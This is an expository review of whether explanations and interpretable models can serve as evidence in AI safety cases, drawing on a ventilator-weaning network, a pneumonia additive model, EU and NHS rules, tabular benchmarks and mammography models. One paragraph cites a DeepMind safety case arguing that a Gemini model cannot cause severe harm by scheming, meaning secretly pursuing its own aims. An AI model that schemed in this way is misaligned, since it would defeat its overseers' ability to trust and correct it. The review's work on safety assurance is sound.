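Clinicians who remove a patient's breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long causes discomfort and risks complications such as pneumonia. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional neural network on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to predict whether a patient will be ready to have the tube removed within the next hour. The network uses 25 items about the patient, including heart rate, level of sedation and ventilator settings.

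They measured performance by the AUC-ROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ready patient above a randomly chosen unready one. The network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. They chose the network because of this gap, although they think a model people can read should be preferred when it performs about as well. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and normally beats a single one, scored only 0.748, so the comparison may have been unfair to the simpler models.

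The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Jia and colleagues break it into narrower claims using Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format.

| Claim | Evidence | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| The data are accurate, complete, balanced and relevant | None given | No |
| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | AUC-ROC comparison | Yes |
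| Training respects the safety requirement | Influential training examples | Partly |
| The software is correctly built | None given | No |
| The model performs well | AUC-ROC comparison | Yes |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Partly |
| Predictions rest on valid clinical factors | DeepLIFT ranking, medical literature, clinicians' opinion | Yes |

The last column gives Jia and colleagues' view of which parts need more work. Explanations support three of the seven claims, all of which concern how the model was trained or how it behaves, rather than how often it is wrong. The requirement itself does not specify a number. An AUC-ROC of 0.923 does not determine how many patients the model would declare ready too early, because that also depends on the score at which it declares them ready. Completing every row would therefore not produce a claim about how often the model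 fails.

### What the three explanations support

Jia and colleagues used the first explanation to help decide which patients to train on. Some patients in the database had needed the tube again within 48 hours, possibly because clinicians had removed it too early. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and accuracy differed only slightly. They then picked at random one test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without the reintubated patients correctly recommended continued ventilation, while the other classified the patient as ready to have the tube removed.

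To find out why, they used influence functions to estimate how the error $L$ on this test patient would change if a training patient $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive value marks a harmful training example. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were failed extubations, and among the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore left these patients out.

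The decision is medically plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. Three in 15 would be unremarkable if a fifth of all the training patients had failed extubations. Other patients on whom the networks disagreed might also support the opposite decision. Counting how often each network declared a patient ready too early would have tested the decision directly.

For the claim about clinical factors, Jia and colleagues averaged DeepLIFT scores over the whole dataset. The five highest-ranked features were the sedation score, the fraction of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Several of these match entries in a published checklist for weaning patients. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Jia and colleagues prefer this kind of ranking to extracted rules because clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on an exact rule.

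A sensible ranking is reassuring, but it would miss two kinds of problem. First, an average can hide a strong effect on a few patients. If age changed the score by 0.4 for one patient in 50 and had no effect on the others, its average effect would be only 0.008. Second, clinicians set the ventilator mode themselves, so a change of mode may mean that they have already begun weaning the patient. A network that relies on the mode could be predicting the clinicians' decision instead of the patient's readiness, and the ranking would look the same in either case. A network that predicts the decision would be of little help to clinicians who wait for its advice.

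The third explanation supports the claim of robustness. The network gave a 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, which meant keeping her on the ventilator. Jia and colleagues used a program called DiCE to generate three counterfactuals with scores below 0.5. Two changed five features and one changed nine. They conclude that at least five features have to change to reverse the prediction, and that the network is therefore robust for this patient.

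The search does not establish that minimum. All three counterfactuals include a successfully completed breathing trial, a different ventilator mode and a drop in one pressure setting from 10 to 5. One of them adds only two small changes, in which blood oxygen saturation falls from 98 to 96 and the volume of each breath rises from 541 to 560. The three shared changes might therefore be enough, or even the breathing trial alone. A few more runs of the network would settle this. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that results from one patient cannot show that the model as a whole is robust.

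They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". Nobody had used the model on patients, and they expect that approval would often require clinical trials. They also accept the criticism that explanations describe what a model does without showing that it is right to do it, and they leave that judgement to clinicians. Clinicians can judge the feature ranking by comparing it with medical knowledge. Robustness is harder for them to judge, because they don't learn from clinical experience how many features ought to change before a prediction does.

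### An argument that a model is interpretable enough

One reason Jia and colleagues give for choosing DeepLIFT is that it avoids the zero gradients that can make an important feature look irrelevant. They do not test whether its scores are faithful for this network. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) had already proposed a reusable argument that makes such an omission easy to see.

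In the top claim of their pattern, the developer states which model is sufficiently interpretable, in what sense, and in what context. The developer supports this claim by arguing that the explanation method is suitable, that explanations reach the right people at the right time and place, and that those people can understand the format. A suitable method must provide the type of explanation the claim calls for and be faithful enough to the model.

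Suppose the claim is that reviewers can use the DeepLIFT ranking before deployment to judge whether the ventilator model relies on valid clinical factors. Applying the pattern to this claim gives the following result.

| Part of the argument | What the claim requires | What Jia and colleagues provide |
|---|---|---|
| Type of explanation | An account of the whole model | Scores for single predictions, averaged over the dataset |
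| Faithfulness | Evidence that the scores match the network's computation | Reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, but no test on this network |
| Time | Before deployment | A ranking produced during validation |
| Setting | Documents available to the people who approve the system | A ranking cited in the safety argument |
| Audience | People who can judge clinical relevance | Consultation with clinicians |
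| Format | A form in which an implausible factor would stand out | A ranked chart that reviewers can compare with a checklist |

Most of the argument is reasonably well supported, but almost nothing supports the claim that the scores are faithful to the network. If the scores are wrong, the clinicians have approved a list that does not describe the network.

Ward and Habli's own example, a DeepMind system for detecting retinal disease, avoids this problem through its design. One network turns a scan of the eye into a map of tissue types, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Ward and Habli claim only that the overall system's logic is transparent to eye specialists, who also work from tissue to diagnosis. They consider the map faithful by definition because it is a step in the computation. A specialist can compare the map with the scan and notice a mistake by the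 first network. However, the second network can still suggest a wrong diagnosis or referral from a correct map, and neither network is interpretable by itself.

Ward and Habli have demonstrated the pattern only on paper and left testing it with practitioners to future work. Completing the pattern establishes only that people can understand the model well enough for a given purpose. A model they understand can still be dangerous, so Ward and Habli place the pattern inside a wider safety case.

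### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In England's National Health Service (NHS), two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require manufacturers of health software and the organisations that deploy it to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case. Neither standard defines how to document an AI model's reasoning. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to these documents at five stages: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling risks, and monitoring after deployment. Gigiu is an independent researcher, and the framework is not official NHS policy.

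Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Averaged SHAP values showed that the model relied heavily on age and white blood cell count but too little on lactate and breathing rate. Gigiu recorded this as a hazard because the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. After the model was retrained with additional data, the SHAP values were more balanced, and the new values went into the safety case.

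The first step uses an explanation well, because it identified a specific hazard from an odd ranking. The second is weaker, because more balanced SHAP values do not show that the model misses fewer patients, and the example gives no count of missed cases before and after retraining. Gigiu treats explanations as corroborating other tests and says that nobody has yet tried the framework in a working NHS service.

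*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted their claims, arguments and evidence into types. About 40 explicitly used tests or user studies as evidence, and only six used evidence about a model's internal mechanism. At most a tenth linked their claims to monitoring after deployment.

One type, the root-cause argument, relies mainly on explanations. The developer lists the observed failures, compares several hypotheses about their cause, fixes the confirmed cause, and infers that the system is now safe. In Lee and colleagues' illustration, a risk-management system kept crashing after long use. Engineers considered memory leaks, corrupted user data and overheating, confirmed the memory leaks, and updated the memory-management software, after which the crashes stopped.

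The strength of this evidence depends on how often the system used to crash. If crashes had occurred at random about once every ten days, a crash-free week would happen by chance about half the time, and a crash-free month only about 5% of the time. Even then, the argument covers only crashes caused by memory leaks, much as Waymo's recall mainly addressed one reason for passing stopped school buses. Lee and colleagues warn that such arguments rely on expert judgement and are prone to confirmation bias. The memory-leak example is only an illustration, but their paper also includes a case study of an AI system that evaluates government tenders.

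Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry instead that companies increasingly decide under time pressure, and that AI tools can now write a safety case that reads well even when nobody involved understands it. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the person who approves a system to make a separate claim that their own understanding is sufficient for the decision, and to support it with evidence.

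That person has to understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. They should be able to reason about each of these four, explain it, predict the effects of a change, challenge it and revise it, which makes 20 abilities to test. They also record what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. For instance, an executive may not know how a particular evaluation works internally, which is acceptable if only its result matters. If the decision depends on how the evaluation works, the executive has to learn it, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or refuse to decide.

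A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks by playing roles at a fictional robotics company that wanted to write product code with an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. They began with a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). It was of limited use because it covered use inside Google, and because Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the fictional company's limit was $10 million. The team replaced the decision to deploy with a less critical one, to invest in better controls and gather more evidence.

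This trial is partial because the team wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding but nobody took them. All six authors took part in the investigation, so their finding that the method is useful is a self-assessment. The most promising test is prediction, which Barrett and colleagues suspect will be particularly important. If a reviewer has learned something about a system from an explanation, they should be able to predict its behaviour on new inputs better than before, and an assessor can score those predictions.

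### What European rules require

Regulators require explanations for several purposes, including safety approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes these purposes by stage in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The EU AI Act's two main provisions on explanation, Articles 13 and 86, concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

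| Provision | Who receives the information | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, during development | Developers, certification staff and others who need to check the model | Explanations of how the model produces its results |
| EASA, in operation | The pilot, air traffic controller or other user | Clear and relevant explanations, in time for the task |
| EASA, after an incident | Investigators | Recorded data that explain the system's behaviour and its interaction with the user |
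| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses the system | Instructions covering accuracy, limits and known risks, and information for interpreting outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision |

EASA's concept paper is guidance rather than law, but it is more relevant to aircraft than the AI Act, which leaves aviation products largely to aviation law. The paper also links explanation to monitoring. The system should detect when its inputs fall outside the conditions it was designed for and record this for investigators.

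The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. These dates govern Article 13. The date for Article 86 is less clear, because it is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the right it grants exists only when a decision relies on a listed high-risk system, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

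Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, and a company can fully respect that right while operating an unsafe system. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses one creditworthy applicant in ten. The bank can truthfully tell each of them what part the model played and that a short credit history was the main reason, but these explanations don't lower the model's error rate. Conversely, a developer could show by extensive testing that a system rarely fails and still be unable to explain an unfavorable decision to the person affected.

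The right also has gaps for safety purposes. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so it produces no explanations of wrong decisions that nobody complains about. It covers only the listed uses and excludes critical infrastructure. A patient whose ventilator model is regulated only as a medical device would have no claim under Article 86.

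Article 13 of the AI Act is closer to safety, because a hospital that knows a model's limits can avoid using it outside them. But telling users about a risk is a different duty from reducing it. Article 9 covers risk management and Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness, and a provider can't satisfy either by supplying explanations. Jia and colleagues make a similar distinction for medical software. They derive three objectives (performance, correctly built software and clinical validity) from guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration and an international forum of device regulators, and they use explanations only for clinical validity.

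### Conditions for accepting an explanation as evidence

An assessor can first ask whether the decision depends on the explanation at all, following the question Barrett and colleagues put to decision-makers. If the safety case would be just as convincing without the explanation, the explanation can stay as background. If a claim would lose its support without it, as the claim about clinical factors would in the ventilator example, the assessor should attach four conditions to the explanation. The example entries show what these conditions could look like for the DeepLIFT ranking.

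| Condition | What the developer records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The method, its settings and baseline, and the version of the model explained | DeepLIFT, with each feature's lowest value as the baseline, on the network trained without failed extubations |
| Faithfulness test | The test, the pass mark and the result | Change the recorded age of 300 random patients within plausible limits; no prediction may be reversed |
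| Range of validity | The inputs and operating conditions that the evidence covers | Patients like those in MIMIC-III, whose records come from one Boston hospital |
| Trigger for re-examination | Events after which the claim no longer counts as supported | Retraining, use at another hospital, or a premature extubation that the ranking does not explain |

The record of the method must be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the explanation. SHAP and LIME can give different results when the sampling changes, so Gigiu recommends reporting how stable an explanation is and storing the explanation with an identifier for the exact model and data. A developer who tries several methods should report all of them. Otherwise the assessor may see only the one that produced the most sensible ranking.

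The developer should set the pass mark before running the faithfulness test. In the example, if changing age reversed no predictions in a random sample of 300 patients, the developer could be 95% confident that it reverses fewer than 1% of predictions overall. This result is more informative than an average score close to zero, and it doesn't depend on DeepLIFT being right. If the explanation is supposed to reveal faults, the test should also include one network with a planted fault and one known to be sound.

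To define the explanation's range of validity, the developer has to state which of the four kinds of claim it supports. A claim about more than a single decision needs further support, such as a proof for a region of inputs or a random sample from the hospital where the model will be used. Jia and colleagues warn that the patients at that hospital can differ greatly from those in the training data.

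Some triggers are easy to define. Jia and colleagues say that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update the model. Gigiu adds thresholds for drift, a gradual change in the data or the explanations. A change in average SHAP values may reflect only a different patient population, but a population change is itself a good reason to check whether the operating conditions have moved outside the stated range.

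Lee and colleagues point out that many applications use a language model whose owner can change it without notice. The developer of such an application needs a contract that requires the owner to report every change. The developer can also rerun a fixed set of inputs every day and suspend the safety claim if the outputs differ by more than their normal variation.

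## Interpretable models against deep networks on tables and images

A developer who offers an explanation as evidence has to show that it matches the network. This step is unnecessary if the reviewer can read the model itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that where a wrong decision can do serious harm, developers should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones, whose computation is simple enough for a person to follow.

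### Explaining a network or replacing it

Suppose a developer fits a short rule list to imitate a network and presents the list as the explanation. Rudin argues that if the list always gave the network's answer, the developer could discard the network and use the list. If the two agree in only 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong about the network, and the user doesn't know which.

A surrogate can agree almost perfectly with the original model and still be wrong about the reasons for its decisions. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history alone. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race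 can reproduce many of the scores without computing them the way COMPAS does.

This dilemma applies to explanations that stand in for the whole network, and a gradient is not one of them. A gradient is weak safety evidence because it does not show how the network behaves at other inputs. This objection differs from Rudin's, but it also favours a model that people can read in full.

Rudin's second claim is that switching to an interpretable model often loses no accuracy. She makes this claim mainly for structured data, meaning tables with naturally meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again improved the predictions much more. In a 2018 competition to explain a black-box model of credit default,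 an additive model that needed no separate explanation won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between interpretable and opaque models on that dataset.

She also compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs, with a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two had similar rates of true and false positives. This is a good argument against paying for COMPAS, but it is not evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand.

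### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Different models often fit a dataset about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If $L(f)$ is the training error of a model $f$, and $f^*$ is the best model in a class $F$, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within $\epsilon$ of the best. *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes it as

$$R = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

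A large Rashomon set may include a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which it must, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) summarises the reasoning. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance $\delta$ of it, then every ball of radius $\delta$ inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model, which is accurate because it is in the set. The set therefore contains at least as many accurate simple models as the number of these balls that fit inside it with their centres at least $2\delta$ apart.

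Noise in the data makes the Rashomon set larger, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). For example, the original braking monitor brakes whenever $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive. A cruder rule, "brake when the closing speed exceeds 0.25", gives a different decision on 12.5% of uniformly distributed inputs. Measured against a perfect record of the monitor's decisions, the formula has an error of zero and the crude rule an error of 12.5%. If 40% of the records are reversed at random, the errors become 40% and 42.5%. With $\epsilon$ at 3 percentage points, the crude rule is now in the Rashomon set.

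Whether that makes it acceptable depends on where the noise comes from. If the outcome is partly unpredictable from the recorded facts, as a patient's survival can be, the simpler rule loses only 2.5 points in use. But if the noise comes only from carelessly entered labels, the simpler rule will still make the wrong decision for one input in eight in use.

The argument fails when the Rashomon set is small, which can happen when the data contain little noise and follow a complicated pattern. It also fails if the simple models do not closely approximate the complex ones. For example, no short rule about individual pixels closely approximates a good image classifier. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests checking the size of the set by running several different kinds of algorithm on the data. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression all perform about the same, the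 set is probably large. This is a rule of thumb, and even if a simple model exists, it may be hard to find.

Membership of the set also depends on average error. The original and flawed monitors differ on 0.25% of inputs, so any tolerance above that admits both. With an interpretable model, a reader can see the flaw. The flawed monitor's formula needs an extra clause for the faulty square, and anyone who read the formula would question that clause.

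A simple model also does not explain the network it replaces. *Can we Agree?* points out that models with nearly equal accuracy may base their predictions on different features.

### A points score

Doctors and criminologists have used points scores for decades, usually designing them by hand. Rudin gives an example that a program called RiskSLIM learned from data, which estimates the probability that a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests and another for passing a higher threshold. Any prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance adds a point, and so does being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older subtracts one. The total $s$ gives the risk

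$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-1)}}$$

which is 26.9% for 0 points, 50.0% for 1 and 73.1% for 2. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. At 45, the same record gives 0 points and 26.9%.

To find the points, the program minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Bigl(1 + e^{-y_i \sum_j b_j x_{i,j}}\Bigr) + \lambda \sum_j \mathbf{1}_{b_j \ne 0}$$

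where $x_{i,j}$ is the value of item $j$ for person $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if that person was arrested and −1 if not, and each $b_j$ is a whole number of points between −10 and 10. The second term charges $\lambda$ for every item with non-zero points, which keeps the score short. The restriction to whole numbers makes the problem much harder than ordinary logistic regression, but Rudin reports that RiskSLIM solves it within minutes for a moderate number of variables.

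A reader can prove properties of this score by hand. Someone aged 40 or over with fewer than two prior arrests loses a point for age and can gain at most one, for a local ordinance, so the estimated risk never exceeds 26.9%. This bound holds for every input that meets these conditions, but it concerns only the model's output. Finding out how often the estimates are wrong still requires data on what people did after release.

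### A sum of curves

A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability. Each $f_j$ is a curve that depends on one feature, so people can plot it and read it. The terms $f_{ij}$ cover a few pairs of features that matter in combination, and people can read those as heat maps. The software shifts every curve so that its average over the training data is zero, which leaves $\beta_0$ as the baseline. An editor can then delete a curve without pushing the average prediction up or down.

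Caruana and colleagues trained such a model on 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. It was meant to predict the risk of death so that a hospital could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. They give −2.197 as the baseline for a death rate of 10%. The age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. For an 86-year-old whose other terms are all zero, the sum is −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847, and the risk is

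$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.847}} = 13.6\%$$

The model also has a negative term for asthma. Suppose it is −0.3. An 86-year-old with asthma then has a total of −2.147 and a risk of 10.5%, which is lower than the risk for an otherwise identical patient without asthma. If the hospital admitted everyone with a risk above 12%, it would send the asthmatic patient home.

### The fault in the pneumonia data

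Researchers had met this pattern in the 1990s, in an earlier study of the same problem. Their most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that learned readable rules produced one linking a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the pattern to decide who could stay at home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

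The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing, and knew ways to correct it. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more intensive care. They chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could change its weight on asthma.

Caruana and colleagues' additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The model's heart rate curve revealed that the data had no values between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

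Testing on held-out patients would not have found the asthma fault, because the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model scores better on this test by predicting that asthmatics do well. Testing on more such patients would only have made the developers more confident. Caruana considers the model suitable for health insurers, but not for treatment decisions until someone repairs it. In safety-case terms, the test data came from the wrong operating conditions, since deploying the model would change who received intensive care.

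Reading the model therefore gave better evidence here than random testing. It also gave better evidence than explaining single predictions, because the asthma term has the same value for every patient with asthma. Unless asthma also appears in one of the model's ten pairs, reading that term is enough to establish that the model lowers the predicted risk of every asthmatic patient.

The repair requires knowledge from outside the data. An editor can set the term to zero, which returns the 86-year-old's risk to 13.6%, or to a positive number such as +0.3, which raises it to 17.6%. The data include too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care to determine which is right. Finding the fault also required knowing that asthma is dangerous. A clinician might have accepted a negative term for an unfamiliar blood marker.

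Size also limits how much of an interpretable model reviewers can examine. A determined team can examine all 56 terms of the pneumonia model. But Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They did not try to present the whole model, and discussed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. These contributions are exactly what the model computed, unlike the output of a post-hoc method. But a reviewer who sees only these 18 contributions is still reading explanations of single decisions, and learns little about the rest of the model.

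### Accuracy on tables

McDermid and colleagues object that interpretable models are less powerful than deep networks. If they are right, a hospital that switched to an interpretable model might catch more faults by reading it but still harm more patients because its predictions are worse. For tables, the answer to whether interpretable models are less powerful has changed since Rudin wrote.

Caruana and colleagues' results supported her claim. On the pneumonia data, their additive model with pairwise interactions had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, an opaque method that adds up many small decision trees. On hospital readmissions, with 195,901 patients in the training set, both scored about 0.783. Logistic regression scored lower on both tasks, at 0.843 and 0.752. Much of the loss in accuracy that people attribute to interpretability may therefore come from restricting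 models to straight-line relationships. This may partly explain why Jia and colleagues' ventilator network outperformed logistic regression.

A model that matches boosted trees on tables no longer matches the best methods. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Such a model reads the labelled rows of a new dataset as part of its input and predicts the remaining rows without further training. TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, compares methods by Elo rating. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means that a method should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the leading neural network had 1,569 points and the best boosted trees had 1,532, which gives the network an expected win rate of 55%. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,859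 points for a foundation model called TabPFN-3.5 and 1,410 for the same kind of boosted trees, which raises the expected win rate to about 93%.

Developers report many of these figures for their own products. But Cheng and colleagues ranked their own model only eleventh, and their rating for TabPFN-3.5 is close to the 1,866 its developers give in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

A second benchmark, BeyondArena, has 142 datasets, including some in which the test rows come from a later period or a different group than the training rows. Cheng and colleagues' BeyondArena tables include linear models, which are the easiest to interpret. The "room for improvement" below is how much lower the best method's error was than the given model's, averaged over the datasets.

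| Method | Elo, 44 regression datasets | Room for improvement | Elo, 98 classification datasets | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,498 | 3.5% | 1,405 | 9.7% |
| TabPFN-3.5, a foundation model | 1,383 | 5.9% | 1,377 | 13.3% |
| CatBoost, tuned boosted trees | 1,162 | 9.3% | 1,158 | 20.8% |
| Tuned linear model | 741 | 25.3% | 918 | 32.2% |

The percentages look larger than the differences in AUC they represent. For two-class problems, TabArena defines error as 1 minus the AUC. If the best method on such a dataset had an AUC of 0.90, the classification averages would correspond to AUCs of about 0.89 for Kumo-Tabular, 0.87 for CatBoost and 0.85 for the linear model. The linear model still won about a quarter of its pairwise comparisons on the classification datasets, so on some of them a developer would lose nothing by using it.

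An additive model with curves should do better than a linear one. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine interpretable methods for regression and seven for classification on a total of 216 real datasets. Two methods were consistently ahead on the regression datasets: the explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves come from boosted trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For classification, no method was reliably best, and the measurable properties of a dataset did not help predict which method would do best on it. A developer should therefore try several before concluding that interpretable models are inaccurate. Because Billa and colleagues compare these methods with one another, their rankings do not show how far the best of them is from a foundation model.

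*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) makes that comparison on one dataset. In a test on 88,413 survey respondents, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, two kinds of boosted trees 0.8430 and 0.8439, an ordinary neural network 0.8432 and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference below 0.005 as negligible, and the explainable boosting machine was not worse than any competitor by that much. It was also thousands of times faster than TabICL. A stronger successor to TabICL has since been released, so the comparison doesn't rule out a gain from the newest models. But five very different methods scored within 0.001 of one another, and the rule of thumb for the Rashomon effect suggests that the survey answers therefore contain little additional predictive information.

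Some neural networks for tables are designed to be interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its network, which predicts from features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, matched boosted trees on two datasets and did slightly worse on three others. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that an additive version of a transformer performed about as well as its opaque counterpart. Both results come from the models' own developers and cover only a few datasets.

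McDermid and colleagues' objection holds for linear models on most tables. For additive models it depends on the dataset, and a developer can check by training one and comparing its accuracy with that of a current foundation model. Rudin proposes making this comparison compulsory, so that anyone who introduces a black box would have to publish the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. The comparison does not establish what consequences a given loss of accuracy would have, or whether to accept it.

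### Accuracy on images

A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so a points score or a sum of curves over pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. Designers of interpretable image models therefore use a deep network to turn the image into a list of numbers, and make only the later steps readable.

In a prototype network, the readable step is a comparison with typical examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built one for handwritten digits. An encoder turns the image $x$ into a code $z$ of 40 numbers. The network holds 15 prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_{15}$, each a code of the same length, and computes the squared distance to each one:

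$$d_j = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$$

It then computes a weighted sum of the distances for each digit from 0 to 9 and chooses the digit with the highest sum. In the simplest version, with one prototype per digit, this means choosing the digit whose prototype is nearest. A decoder turns each prototype's code back into a picture, so a user can see that the network classified an image as a 4 because the image's code was closest to that of a particular 4. During training, penalties keep every prototype close to some training image and every training image close to some prototype.

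The prototype network classified 99.22% of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits correctly. Two similar networks without prototypes reached 99.23% and 99.24%, a difference of one or two images. Almost every modern network does well on this task, so the result doesn't establish that prototypes would leave accuracy intact on harder images. Rudin reports that a later version was also about as accurate as the networks it was derived from. That version compares parts of a photograph with prototypical parts, such as a sparrow's head or throat.

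A medical comparison gives a less favourable result. Mirai is a deep network that uses four mammograms to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) first tested what Mirai relies on by replacing the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then predicted a low risk every time, even for patients with visible lesions, so it evidently depends on differences between the two breasts.

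They then built AsymMirai, which uses the same kind of first stage as Mirai but replaces the rest with a simple calculation. It compares corresponding places in the left and right breast, finds the region with the greatest difference in each of the two views, and averages the two differences to give the risk score. The table shows the areas under the curve for both models, with 95% confidence intervals where the two models' intervals have the same or nearly the same width.

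| Cancer within | Patients | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 (0.73 to 0.85) | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.89) |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 (0.65 to 0.71) | 0.72 (0.69 to 0.76) |
| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 (0.63 to 0.69) | 0.71 (0.68 to 0.74) |

Mirai and AsymMirai scored the same patients, and the direct test found a significant difference between them at all three horizons. Donnelly and colleagues nevertheless describe the performance as similar and point out that the intervals overlap. At one year, Mirai ranks a patient with cancer below one without it in 16% of pairs and AsymMirai in 21%, almost a third more errors. The comparison may also favor AsymMirai, because its developers trained it on other patients from the same collection of mammograms, while Mirai's training data came from elsewhere.

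A radiologist can see where AsymMirai found the greatest difference between the two breasts. In some false alarms, the highlighted region showed that the cause was a badly positioned breast or an implant missing from one view, so a radiologist could have discounted the score. For 183 patients in whom the model highlighted the same tissue at successive screenings, its AUC for cancer within three years was 0.92. That figure needs confirmation on new patients, because the researchers appear to have picked the limit for "the same tissue" after seeing which one worked.

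AsymMirai's readable calculation did not remove a disparity between groups. At three years, its AUC was 0.63 for African American patients and 0.73 for White patients, compared with 0.69 and 0.77 for Mirai.

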